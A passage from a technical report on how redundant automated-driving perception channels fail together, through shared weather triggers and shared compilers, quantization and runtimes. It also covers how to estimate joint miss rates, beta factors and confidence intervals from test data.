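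| 3D-LRF with a camera and RAF | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

The lidar–radar systems lost 18 and 30 points in the recordings where the camera was useless. This is fairly strong evidence that severe weather degrades all three sensors together. The systems had no such loss when the camera was only partially blocked.

Adding a blocked camera made both systems worse, so the failure was a cascade as well as a common-cause failure. Park and colleagues' method, RAF, estimates which parts of an image are reliable and gives the rest less weight. It brought the scores back to about the level without a camera, but could not make up for the weather's effect on the lidar and radar.

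Average precision combines misses and false alarms, so these scores do not convert into a joint miss rate. Only 9 of the 58 recorded sequences had a fully blocked camera, and they differ from the others in ways besides weather. Every system that Park and colleagues compared scored higher in fog than in normal weather. L4DR without a camera, for instance, scored 89.7 in fog, 76.8 in normal weather and 53.8 in heavy snow. Fog presumably does not help detection, so the foggy scenes must have been easier in some other way.

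*Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025), which also used K-Radar, found that camera–lidar fusion deteriorated markedly in rain and snow, while combinations that included radar were less affected. In one heavy-snow scene, snow buildup on the lidar blocked its view of vehicles ahead.

Missing labels in K-Radar may hide some joint misses. *DinoRADE* (2026) estimates that weather at least partly blocked the camera in about 17,200 of the dataset's 35,000 frames, and reports that its detector found real objects that had no label. One revision of the dataset filled in missing labels automatically from lidar and camera data, but a car hidden from both sensors by snow would probably have stayed unlabelled.

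Training and test recordings also usually contain the same kinds of weather, as *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the networks would perform in kinds of weather absent from their training data.

### Triggers that cross sensor types

Some shared triggers have nothing to do with weather. Radar and lidar work on different physical principles, but both channels can miss the same stopped car on a clear day. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They note that radar and lidar software can both have trouble telling stationary objects from the background. A stopped car moves relative to a radar sensor the same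 way a bridge or road sign does, so a filter that removes the background may remove the car too.

An introductory example in the framework has three sensors that miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues assume, for a first analysis only, that the sensors fail independently, which gives an estimated failure probability of 1.1 in 100,000 under 2oo3 voting. If a shared blind spot defeated lidar and radar on just 1 encounter in 10,000, the true probability would be at least nine times the estimate. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case.

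A trigger can also affect more than perception. Werling and colleagues note that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery. Ignoring delays, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 14 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road, but needs 24 metres at 4 m/s² on a wet one. If two channels both detect a pedestrian at 20 metres, the car can stop in time on the dry road, but on the wet road both channels fail together. An analyst who tests detection and braking separately and combines the results as if they were independent will underestimate the risk.

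### From a list of conditions to a joint miss rate

The analysis starts with a list of what ISO 21448, the automotive standard for hazards caused by performance limits, calls triggering conditions. The list draws on sensor physics, crash reports and each channel's processing rules. Engineers normally drop factors with weak effects, but Werling and colleagues keep a weak factor if it acts on several redundant channels. For example, spray from lorries might raise each channel's miss rate from 0.1% to 1% on 1% of demands. Each channel's overall miss rate would rise by only 9%, which a test could easily fail to detect, but joint misses would double.

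Next, the analyst estimates what share of demands occurs in each condition, which may differ from the share of time or distance. If 5% of driving hours are foggy but fewer people walk in fog, 2% of pedestrian encounters might occur in it.

The team then tests the channels in each condition, recording all of them on the same encounters so that joint misses are visible. Changing one condition at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, a slightly dirty lens may be harmless until the sun is low. Werling and colleagues simulated a test of how four factors affect detection distance. They missed the effect of the other vehicle's angle in 100 runs that changed one factor at a time, because the angle had no effect at low speed, but found it in 96 runs that covered all 16 combinations.

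The analyst combines the results by multiplying each condition's joint miss rate by that condition's share of demands and adding the products. The following example uses invented values and assumes that misses are independent within each condition.

| Condition | Share of demands | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Radar misses | Camera and lidar both miss, per 10,000 | Camera and radar both miss, per 10,000 |
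|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Darkness or low sun | 15% | 5% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Fog | 4.9% | 10% | 10% | 1% | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| Wet snow on the sensors | 0.1% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| All | 100% | 1.4% | 0.67% | 1.05% | 11.4 | 5.3 |

The radar misses more pedestrians than the lidar, but it is the better sensor to pair with the camera, because the camera and radar have less than half as many joint misses as the camera and lidar. Wet snow accounts for more than half of the joint misses in each pair, although it affects only 1 demand in 1,000.

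The analyst should check that the channels fail independently within each condition, because a single label such as "fog" covers many densities. Suppose four-fifths of the foggy encounters in the opening example happen in light fog, where each channel misses 2% of pedestrians, and the rest in dense fog, where each misses 42%. Each channel still misses 10% on average in fog, but the number of pedestrians missed by both rises from 5 to about 18 in 10,000. If the measured joint miss rate in a condition clearly exceeds the product of the two channels' miss rates, the analyst should split the condition further or use the measured joint rate.

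Rare combinations of conditions need their own tests, because ten thousand ordinary encounters would include only about ten with wet snow on the sensors. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain that the example calculation of test distance in ISO 21448 assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate. Joint misses caused by weather cluster on bad days, so adding distance helps less than it seems to, and a million kilometres driven in summer provide little evidence about a snowstorm.

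Werling and colleagues re-enact rare situations on a test track and keep the raw sensor recordings to test each new software version. Engineers can also add simulated faults to recordings. Possenti and colleagues provide 94 routines for doing so, at up to four levels of severity, but their toolkit handles camera, lidar and radar recordings separately. If a team lets it place fog at random in each recording, the fog will rarely affect all the sensors at once, and the test will make the channels look independent. The team has to schedule fog at the same time and density for every sensor.

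### Detecting degradation and leaving the operating domain

A car that recognises fog can slow down, hand over to the driver or stop. The value of this defence depends on how often the detector works when the channels do not:

$$P(\text{unprotected joint miss}) = P(\text{both miss}) \times P(\text{no timely detection} \mid \text{both miss}).$$

In the opening example, both channels miss 5 in 10,000 pedestrians. If the detector recognises fog in 90% of foggy encounters, at the same rate whether or not the channels miss, 0.5 misses in 10,000 remain. But if it recognises fog in only 40% of the encounters where both channels miss, 3 in 10,000 remain. The overall 90% rate is not enough to distinguish these cases, because joint misses make up only 1% of foggy encounters and so barely affect it.

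A detector of poor visibility that uses the same camera as the system it monitors is especially likely to fail when it is needed. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving. This driver-assistance system relies on cameras alone, as Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not recognise that conditions such as glare or airborne dust had impaired its view, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same obscured view had apparently caused both vehicle detection and the warning meant to protect against missed vehicles to fail.

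According to Tesla's analysis, an updated degradation detector might have affected three of the nine crashes. Crash reports cannot show how often the detector works, because a timely alert that prevents a crash produces no report. NHTSA also suspects under-reporting, because of limits in Tesla's data and labelling.

The investigation was still open in July 2026, and according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*, it covers 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla three questions that are worth asking about any channel: which conditions the system cannot recognise, how long it takes to recognise the others and alert the driver, and how far it can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

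Comparing channels is a weak way to detect a shared trigger. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a monitor with 18 tests, each of which compares two outputs from the lidar, camera, radar and fusion software. If fog makes the camera and lidar miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree and the test between them passes. The radar's output may still differ from theirs, but a monitor might then identify the radar as faulty, much as the A321's computers rejected the one sensor that had not frozen. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) assumes that only one sensor is faulty at a time. Evidence that doesn't depend on comparing channels should work better, such as lidar returns from droplets just in front of the car, or the camera's failure to detect a mapped road sign that should already be visible.

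Fog still belongs in the analysis when the operating domain excludes it. Some designs, including the driverless-train detector described earlier, assume that the system will detect bad weather, but even a detector that never fails needs time to do so. At 100 km/h, a car that takes 3 seconds to recognise a fog bank and 10 more to hand over control travels about 360 metres, and any pedestrian on that stretch is still a demand on the channels. The driver who takes over then looks through the same fog, so the human fallback also shares the trigger.

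## Checking compilers, quantization and inference runtimes

Two channels can use different sensors and separately trained networks but still depend on the same software to run on the car's chips. A converter exports each network to an exchange format such as ONNX, a compiler rewrites it to run faster, and an inference runtime executes it. A fault in any of these shared tools can affect both channels, even if they have separate boards and power supplies.

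The tools treat a network as a graph of mathematical steps called operators, such as adding two arrays. A kernel is the low-level routine that carries out an operator on a particular chip.

### Which inputs a tool fault affects

The table lists faults that can occur without an error message when two different networks pass through the same tools. The last column is inferred from how each fault arises, not measured.

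| Step | Silent fault | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Export | The converter gives an operator a slightly different meaning | Often all inputs, in every network that uses the operator |
| Graph optimisation | The compiler merges or deletes steps wrongly | Often all inputs, in networks with the same sequence of steps |
| Operator replacement | The low-level version mishandles extreme values | Inputs that produce such values, which may differ between networks |
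| Quantization | Rounding shifts the outputs, or a bad number range distorts them | Inputs near each network's decision boundary, or nearly all inputs if the range is bad |
| Kernel selection | The library picks a routine that rounds differently | Inputs near each network's decision boundary |
| Execution | The runtime reuses old results or moves to a slower processor | Every input while the condition lasts |

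Faults that affect all inputs do the most damage but are the easiest to find. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) gave Qualcomm's tools an image classifier that another tool had already quantized. The chip did not use the number ranges supplied with the classifier, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, yet the network compiled and ran without an error. Running a few dozen labelled images on the chip would have exposed the fault.

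A fault with a rare trigger is harder to find. If an operator gives wrong results for very large values, and low sun produces such values in two camera networks, both may miss the same pedestrian in the glare even though they pass every test in ordinary light. The networks are more likely to share a trigger in their first layers, which work directly on the image, than in later layers, where their internal values have less in common.

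A runtime can also fail by being slow. Shin found one that listed its GPU software as available but silently ran on the CPU, taking 11.83 milliseconds per image instead of 0.41. If two channels share that runtime, both may detect a pedestrian correctly but too late.

### How often the tools give wrong outputs

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines torch.compile, the compiler for the widely used PyTorch framework. Of 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports filed over a year, 57 described compiled networks that silently gave wrong outputs. The researchers then analysed 116 confirmed bugs of this kind from a two-year period. Of these, 44 arose in handling operators, 39 in managing memory and 23 in building the graph.

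In one of the graph bugs, a small program should have returned the next number from a list each time it ran. It returned the correct number four times and then kept repeating the fourth, because the compiler had reused an outdated graph. A test that runs each compiled network only once cannot find such a bug. Five existing testing tools together detected 33.8% of the bugs in the researchers' benchmark, and none of the graph bugs.

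Three other studies counted crashes as well as wrong outputs. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare et al., 2023) examined converters to ONNX. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2026) examined the part of torch.compile that builds the graph, and *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) examined five runtimes for language models.

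| Study | Bugs or failures | Crashes | Wrong or inconsistent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajal and colleagues | 200 | 56% | 33% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 123 | 72% | 23% |
| Liu and colleagues | 929 | 65% | 13% |

The last column probably understates the problem, because users notice crashes more easily than wrong outputs. Bug counts also don't give a failure probability per demand, since a bug may affect anywhere from almost no images to all of them.

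Jajal and colleagues came closer to measuring a failure rate by converting whole networks. Afterwards, 20 of 1,605 real networks (1%) behaved differently, compared with 320 of 3,544 randomly generated ones (9%). Their test flagged any output difference of a ten-millionth or more, so some of these changes might never alter a decision. The networks whose behaviour changed tended to share sequences of operators, which suggests that the 1% figure may not hold for an unusual design.

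Compiler faults can also damage a network during training. According to Li and colleagues, a silent torch.compile bug kept OLMo, an openly published language model, from converging to a low error in training. The developers could see that something was wrong, but a milder fault might leave a network that seems to train normally and handles some inputs badly. Two teams using the same compiler version could both end up with such a network. Comparing the deployed network with the trained one would not reveal the damage, because the trained one already contains it. The provenance table therefore needs the compiler versions used for both training and deployment.

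### What quantization changes

Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers (INT8) instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32). The quantization tool usually runs calibration images through the network first, to choose the range of values the integers must cover. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that quantized language models usually stayed within 1% of their original accuracy but changed many individual answers. It called these changes flips.

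*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) measured flips in four image classifiers and one text classifier, using the documented settings of four conversion tools. All 34 strict FP32 conversions reproduced every decision of the original network. The INT8 conversions did not, as these examples from 7,854 images show.

| Network | Tool | Decisions changed | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
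|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.1% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | ExecuTorch | 2.5% | −0.48 |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.4% | −0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | TensorRT | 8.1% | −1.9 |
| EfficientNet | ExecuTorch | 17% | −9.3 |
| EfficientNet | TensorRT | 98% | −84 |

An accuracy test would catch both EfficientNet builds but would pass ONNX Runtime's version of ResNet-50. Of the about 320 decisions that build changed, 114 went from right to wrong, 102 went from wrong to right, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another. A safety analysis should count the 114 right-to-wrong changes, which *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (2026) calls negative flips.

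Where accuracy held up, the flips occurred mostly on images for which the original network gave its top two answers similar probabilities. Rane measured the difference between these probabilities, called the margin. For one network, 84% of the flips were among the 10% of images with the smallest margins.

The flips also depend on the calibration images. Two ONNX Runtime builds of ResNet-50, calibrated on different sets of 256 images, disagreed on 3.4% of decisions, almost as often as either disagreed with the original model. A team that repeats the conversion with new calibration images should therefore treat the result as a new channel and test it again.

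#### Whether two quantized networks change on the same inputs

ExecuTorch and LiteRT flipped the same ResNet-50 images about 32 times as often as they would have if their flips were independent. Their flip rates imply that about 1.9% of all decisions changed in both builds, which is almost four-fifths of the decisions that changed in each. Every other pair of tools shared flips at least 6.8 times as often as independence would predict. But all these builds came from one trained network and so had the same margins. Two different networks would probably share fewer flips, though some images are hard for both.

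Counting shared flips is not enough, because quantization also creates a joint miss when one channel newly misses a pedestrian the other already missed. Suppose two detectors each miss 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, including 30 that both miss. After quantization, each newly misses 20 and newly detects 20, so their miss rates stay the same. If 5 of the new misses are shared and each channel also newly misses 6 that the other already missed, there are 17 new joint misses. If the new detections remove 5 old joint misses, the total rises from 30 to 42. Checking each channel's miss rate separately would not reveal this 40% increase.

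The miss rates and joint misses in the analysis should therefore come from the quantized builds running on their own chips.

#### Copies of one network on two processors

Some designs run the same network on two processors and compare the outputs to detect hardware faults. Shin tested this arrangement with one INT8 file on several processors and 1,000 images. Processors with the same integer kernel agreed on all 1,000 decisions, while those with different kernels agreed on 958 to 965. At FP32, every pair tested agreed on all 1,000. A monitor that compares INT8 outputs from different kernels could therefore report a fault on about 4% of such images when both processors are working correctly.

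Using the same kernel on both processors removes these disagreements, but a bug in that kernel then affects both. Sharing a kernel may also be hard to arrange, because mathematical libraries choose kernels by chip and array shape. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that two chip architectures need not use the same one.

### Telling a bug from a rounding difference

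In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) replaced a single INT8 kernel in a language-model runtime. Each version of the runtime reproduced its own text exactly, but the two versions agreed on none of 64 texts. When any one layer was given identical inputs, the two versions' outputs differed by at most the gap between neighbouring numbers in the output format. Both kernels computed the same integer sums exactly but scaled and rounded them differently, and neither had a bug in the usual sense.

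A wrongly deleted operator is an ordinary software bug, because there is a correct result to compare against and someone can fix the error. Existing rules for confidence in tools apply to such bugs. Under ISO 26262, the automotive standard for functional safety, the team assesses whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce a fault into safety-related software, and how likely later checks are to catch it. The less likely those checks are to catch the fault, the more evidence the team needs that the tool works. The team cannot count the redundant channel as one of those checks if the same compiler built both channels.

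Rounding differences occur even when the tool works as designed, so the team has to measure them and count them in the channel's miss rate. The original network's decision margin helps to distinguish rounding differences from bugs. The team should look for a bug if a build changes a decision that the original network made with a large margin, or if an FP32 conversion changes more than a handful of decisions.

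### Testing the deployed build against a reference

A differential test runs the same inputs through two builds of a network and compares the outputs. It needs no labels, so a team can use large amounts of unlabelled driving data, and labelling mistakes cannot hide a difference. The test cannot find errors that both builds share.

1. **Measure the reference's own variation.** The reference is the trained network in its original framework at full precision. The team runs it twice and expects identical outputs. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested language models that choose from fixed options. Restarting the server or changing the runtime, batch size or kernel altered up to 22 of 2,400 decisions, while 8-bit quantization altered 21 to 51 and 4-bit quantization 84 to 139. Without the first figure, a team could blame quantization for changes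 that a restart had caused.
2. **Convert without quantization.** Rane's results suggest that a strict FP32 conversion should change no decisions. TensorRT's default setting, which allows lower-precision arithmetic, changed up to 9 of 7,854.
3. **Add quantization and compare again.** The team records every negative flip and recounts the joint misses of the two channels.
4. **Repeat the test on the target chip.** The test should include long sequences, restarts and response times, and a log of the kernels that ran. Blagojevich and Sunderland used a software library that chose a kernel according to which packages were installed, without reporting its choice.

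The choice of inputs matters in every step. Before converting anything, Rane selected the 200 images with the smallest margins from a separate pool. The decision on at least one of these images flipped in each of the 40 image-classifier builds that changed 0.5% or more of all decisions. One LiteRT build changed the decisions on 51 of the 200, compared with 10 of 200 random images. A small-margin set detects change well but overstates how often it occurs. It may also miss bugs triggered by extreme values, so the team needs inputs with glare, darkness, empty scenes and damaged sensor data.

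A test that finds no changed decisions only puts an upper limit on how often conversion changes them. Rane's 7,854 images had no flips, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 4 in 10,000. That is four times the rate at which two independent channels would both miss a pedestrian if each missed 1% of them. Showing with the same confidence that conversion changes at most 1 decision in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent inputs without a change.

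#### Shared code before and after the network

Preprocessing code resizes images, corrects colours or aligns sensor readings before the network runs. If both channels share this code, it belongs in the system model as a separate element, like a shared camera. Shin found that resizing and cropping images differently changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the effect of quantization.

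Rane prepared the images once and gave every tool the same arrays. This isolates the converter but doesn't test the preprocessing, so a team should also run a comparison that starts from raw sensor recordings. The code that runs after the network can also affect whether runtimes agree. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) compared several runtimes, and 72% of 672 checks passed. For object detectors, sorting the candidate boxes in a fixed order before removing duplicates restored agreement.

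### What a second toolchain protects against and costs

Building one channel with a different converter, compiler and runtime keeps a bug in one set of tools from reaching both channels, but the two sets may be less independent than their names suggest. ExecuTorch and LiteRT, the pair with the most shared flips, use similar kernels. Liu and colleagues found that the patterns of symptoms and causes in different runtimes had correlations above 0.5. This means developers make similar kinds of mistakes, but not necessarily that two runtimes fail on the same input. The lineage record should list the kernel libraries inside each tool, as it lists the backbone inside each network.

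The second toolchain also has to work with the network. Two of the four tools in Rane's study could not produce a working INT8 version of DeiT, an image classifier. In Shin's tests, one compiler left most of a detector running on the CPU, and each image took about a second. A team may have to redesign a channel to suit the second toolchain. Every release also needs a second conversion, calibration and round of differential tests, and the team needs engineers who know both sets of tools.

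A second toolchain can also reduce safety. Suppose it raises channel B's misses from 100 to 120 per 10,000 pedestrians, and channel A also misses 5 of the extra 20. The change must then prevent more than 5 other joint misses per 10,000 to improve safety. If differential tests have already shown that tool bugs affect at most 1 decision in 100,000, the change can prevent at most 0.1 joint misses per 10,000. A second toolchain makes more sense when it is about as accurate as the first, or when the team cannot test the first one thoroughly.

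## Estimating beta factors and coincident-failure probabilities from test data

To estimate how strongly two channels depend on each other, a team runs both deployed builds on the same demands and records which channels miss each one. The channels' separate miss rates don't show how many misses they share, which could be none or all. In an invented test, each channel misses 1,000 of 100,000 pedestrians, including 300 that both miss.

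| | B misses | B detects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| A detects | 700 | 98,300 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Independent channels would both miss about 10 pedestrians, so this pair has 30 times as many joint misses as independence predicts.

### From the counts to correlation and beta

Let A equal 1 on a demand that channel A misses and 0 otherwise, and define B the same way. Each has mean p, the miss rate, and variance p(1 − p). The product AB is 1 only when both channels miss, so its mean is P(both), and the covariance of A and B is P(both) − p². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the error correlation:

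$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{both}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

In the example, ρ = (0.003 − 0.0001)/0.0099 ≈ 0.293. The conditional failure probability c is the share of A's misses that B also makes, here 300/1,000 = 0.30. Dividing the formula for P(both) by p shows how the two relate:

$$c = p + \rho(1-p).$$

The beta factor also removes chance coincidences, but in a slightly different way. It splits the joint misses into a shared-cause part, βp, and a chance part, ((1 − β)p)². Setting their sum equal to P(both) and solving for β gives

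$$\beta = 1 - \frac{1-\sqrt{1-4\,(p-P(\text{both}))}}{2p} \approx 0.295.$$

Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that correlation and conditional failure probability are nearly equal when the miss probability p is small. The two measures differ when misses are common or dependence is weak.

| Each channel misses | Both miss | c | ρ | β |
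|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.30 | 0.293 | 0.295 |
| 1% | 0.012% | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.436 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The channels in the last pair fail independently. Each misses 20% of all cases, so each also misses 20% of the cases the other misses, which gives c = 0.20. Treating this value as a beta factor would mean reporting a shared cause that does not exist. If two channels share fewer misses than expected by chance, ρ is negative and the beta-factor model does not apply.

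Lagos and Ávila cite generic betas of about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant hardware, with higher values when components share their environment, design or maintenance. The beta for the pair in the example is well above that range, but the team cannot tell from beta alone whether it could remove a coupling or whether the pedestrians were hard to detect.

### Confidence intervals and clustered demands

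If the 100,000 demands are independent, the count of 300 joint misses has a 95% confidence interval of 267 to 336, which corresponds to a joint miss rate of 0.27% to 0.34%. The interval for c, 0.27 to 0.33, depends on the 1,000 misses of channel A rather than on all 100,000 demands. The intervals for ρ and β are about 0.27 to 0.32.

Statistical software often calculates the interval for a correlation with Fisher's transformation, which assumes normally distributed measurements. Here it would give 0.287 to 0.299, less than a quarter of the correct width. A bootstrap avoids this assumption by drawing 100,000 demands at random from the log with replacement, recalculating ρ and β, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

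Demands from the same drive are rarely independent. Suppose the 300 joint misses came from 30 foggy drives with ten each. The test then contains about 30 independent events, and the interval widens to between 202 and 428 joint misses. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole drives instead of single encounters. If one snowstorm caused most of the joint misses, even this interval would be unreliable, because the test would contain only one such storm.

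Berk and colleagues separate causes of error by how long they last. A gust of rain or a low sun can cause errors in several consecutive measurements, so they count each run of errors as one event. Weather that lasts for hours changes the error rate, so they use a separate rate for each kind of weather.

### Channels with different miss rates

For unequal channels, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both}) = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

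Suppose B misses 3,000 of the 100,000 pedestrians instead of 1,000, and the two channels still miss 300 in common. If they failed independently, we would now expect 30 joint misses. B misses 30% of the pedestrians that A misses, but A misses only 10% of those that B misses, and the correlation between their misses falls to 0.16.

To fit a beta-factor model, the analyst can estimate the probability s that a shared cause makes both channels miss:

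$$P(\text{both}) = s + (p_A - s)(p_B - s).$$

Here s is about 0.28%, which gives a beta of 0.28 for A and 0.09 for B.

### When the test finds no joint misses

If both channels miss the same demand with probability q, the chance of no joint misses in n independent demands is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. Showing that q is at most one in a million therefore takes about 3 million demands without a joint miss. If the plan allows one joint miss, the limit rises to 4.7/n and the test needs 4.7 million demands.

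The team has to fix the number of demands and the allowed misses in advance. Suppose it plans 3 million demands, sees one joint miss and then decides to continue to 4.7 million. Betschinske and colleagues explain that extending a test this way gives an unsafe system a second chance to pass by luck, so the true confidence is below 95%.

A test of reliable channels can easily show no joint misses even when their failures are strongly dependent. Suppose channels A and B each miss 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, and a test of 100,000 pedestrians finds ten misses per channel and no joint misses. Independence predicts 0.001 joint misses, but if B had a 20% chance of missing each pedestrian that A missed, the test would still find none about 11% of the time. Because B detected all ten pedestrians that A missed, the 95% upper limit on B's probability of failure given a miss by A is 26%.

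Clustering weakens the result further. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses the Klotz model, which adds a parameter λ, the probability that one failure is followed by another on the next demand. Applied to joint misses, the model gives

$$P(\text{no joint miss in } n \text{ demands}) = (1-q)\left(1-\frac{q(1-\lambda)}{1-q}\right)^{n-1}.$$

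For rare joint misses in a long test, the upper limit becomes about 3/(n(1 − λ)). If λ is 0.9, showing that the probability of a joint miss is at most one in a million takes 30 million demands instead of 3 million. If λ is 1, the whole test counts as a single demand, because a system that starts in a working state never leaves it. A test without joint misses contains no information about λ, so the analyst has to justify the value of λ from other data. When failures do occur, their order matters as well as their number. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that the number of consecutive failures had a significant effect on the confidence that a test supports.

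### Why proving low correlation saves no test data

If two channels fail independently, testing them separately takes far fewer demands than testing them as a pair. When each channel misses at most 1 in 1,000 demands, both miss the same demand at most once in a million. For 95% confidence in that joint rate, each channel's rate needs 97.5% confidence, which takes about 3,700 demands without a miss. With a separate test set for each channel, the total is about 7,400 demands, compared with 3 million for testing the pair directly.

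Gottschalk and colleagues show that this saving shrinks quickly if the channels are dependent. The full saving requires a correlation no larger than about p, here 0.001. A correlation of 0.01 limits the saving to a factor of about 100, and using separate test sets with stricter confidence levels reduces it to about 40.

In the paper's full-scale example, a team would need 1.5 trillion labelled images, by the most favourable estimate, to show directly that a car's perception is safer than human drivers. This estimate rests on several rough assumptions. Two independent subsystems would reduce the number to 52 million, but two with a correlation of 0.01 would still require about 37 billion.

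The team also has to show that the correlation is low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate the sample for the most favourable case, in which the true correlation is zero. The estimate of ρ then has a standard error of about 1/√n. To bound ρ by p = √p_tol, where p_tol is the tolerable joint miss rate, the test needs

$$n \approx \frac{z^2}{p_{tol}}$$

demands, where z² is 2.7 for a one-sided 95% limit. For a tolerable rate of one in a million, that is 2.7 million demands, about as many as testing the whole system directly.

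The expected counts of joint misses explain why the two numbers are so close. In 2.7 million demands, two independent channels that each miss 1 in 1,000 will miss together about 2.7 times. If their correlation is 0.001, they will miss together about 5.4 times. The test has to distinguish these cases using only a handful of joint misses. The formula is optimistic, because observing three joint misses gives a 95% upper limit of 7.8 on the expected count, which does not exclude 5.4. Distinguishing the cases reliably would take 6 million demands or more.

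Choosing different targets for the individual channels does not reduce the number of test demands needed. To show that B misses at most a fraction c of the demands that A misses, the team needs about 3/c misses by A, with none shared by B. If A misses a fraction p of ordinary demands, collecting that many misses takes about 3/(pc) demands. Since pc is the target joint miss rate, the total is always about 3 divided by that target.

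The team could do less test driving if it obtained channel A's misses from another source. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method in ISO 21448 that splits the rate of a hazardous event into the rate of a trigger and the probability of the event given that trigger. The team can estimate the two from different data, as long as it divides the permitted statistical error between them. A miss by channel A could serve as the trigger, and recordings from an earlier vehicle could supply many such misses. But the team would have to show that the old recordings produce the same kinds of misses as the new vehicle will encounter, which Betschinske and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

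### What a chi-squared test can show

A chi-squared test compares the four counts in the table with those expected under independence. For a two-by-two table, its statistic is

$$\chi^2 = n\hat\rho^{\,2},$$

where ρ̂ is the measured correlation. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The example with 300 joint misses gives about 8,600, so those channels are clearly dependent. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise rejected independence for their pairs of networks, even on the most uncertain images, where the correlation was lowest.

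A result below 3.84 does not show that the channels are independent, because a small test can fail to detect even strong dependence. For example, if a test has 2,000 demands, each channel misses 20 of them, and exactly one of those misses is common to both, the statistic is 3.3, which is not significant. Yet the channels share 5% of their misses, five times the share that independence predicts, and the 95% interval for that share runs from 0.1% to 25%.

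The usual approximation behind the test is also unreliable when the expected number of joint misses is below about five. Reaching five takes 50,000 demands if each channel misses 1% of them, and 5 million if each misses 0.1%.

Very large tests can find statistically significant correlations that may be too small to matter. With 10 million demands, a correlation of 0.001 gives a chi-squared statistic of about 10, which is significant. If each channel misses 1% of demands, this correlation raises the expected number of joint misses by only about 10% compared with independent channels.

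A safety analysis should instead start from the largest joint miss rate the system can tolerate and check whether the upper confidence limit is below it. In the test of 2,000 demands, one joint miss gives an upper limit of about 24 in 10,000. An analyst who relied on the non-significant result and multiplied the two miss rates would have claimed 1 in 10,000.

### The beta-binomial model for three or more sensors

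Pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more channels all fail together. Berk and colleagues use a beta-binomial model to estimate this frequency. On each demand, every sensor fails with the same probability Θ, independently of the others, but Θ varies between demands according to a beta distribution. This is Eckhardt and Lee's model with a beta-distributed difficulty function. The beta distribution is unrelated to the beta factor.

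For N sensors, the probability that exactly k fail is

$$P(K=k) = \binom{N}{k}\frac{\mathrm{B}(\theta_1+k,\;\theta_2+N-k)}{\mathrm{B}(\theta_1,\theta_2)}, \qquad \theta_1 = \frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho}, \quad \theta_2 = \frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho},$$

where B is the beta function, available in any statistics package. Adding a third channel like the first two to the example gives the following predictions per 100,000 demands.

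| Model | All three miss | At least two miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent channels | 0.1 | 30 |
| Beta factor of 0.295 | 295 | 310 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.293 | 138 | 625 |

The two dependent models fit every pair equally well, but the beta-binomial model predicts half as many failures of a 1oo3 system and twice as many of a 2oo3 system as the other model. If neither model matches the number of triple misses in the test, the analyst should use the observed counts directly.

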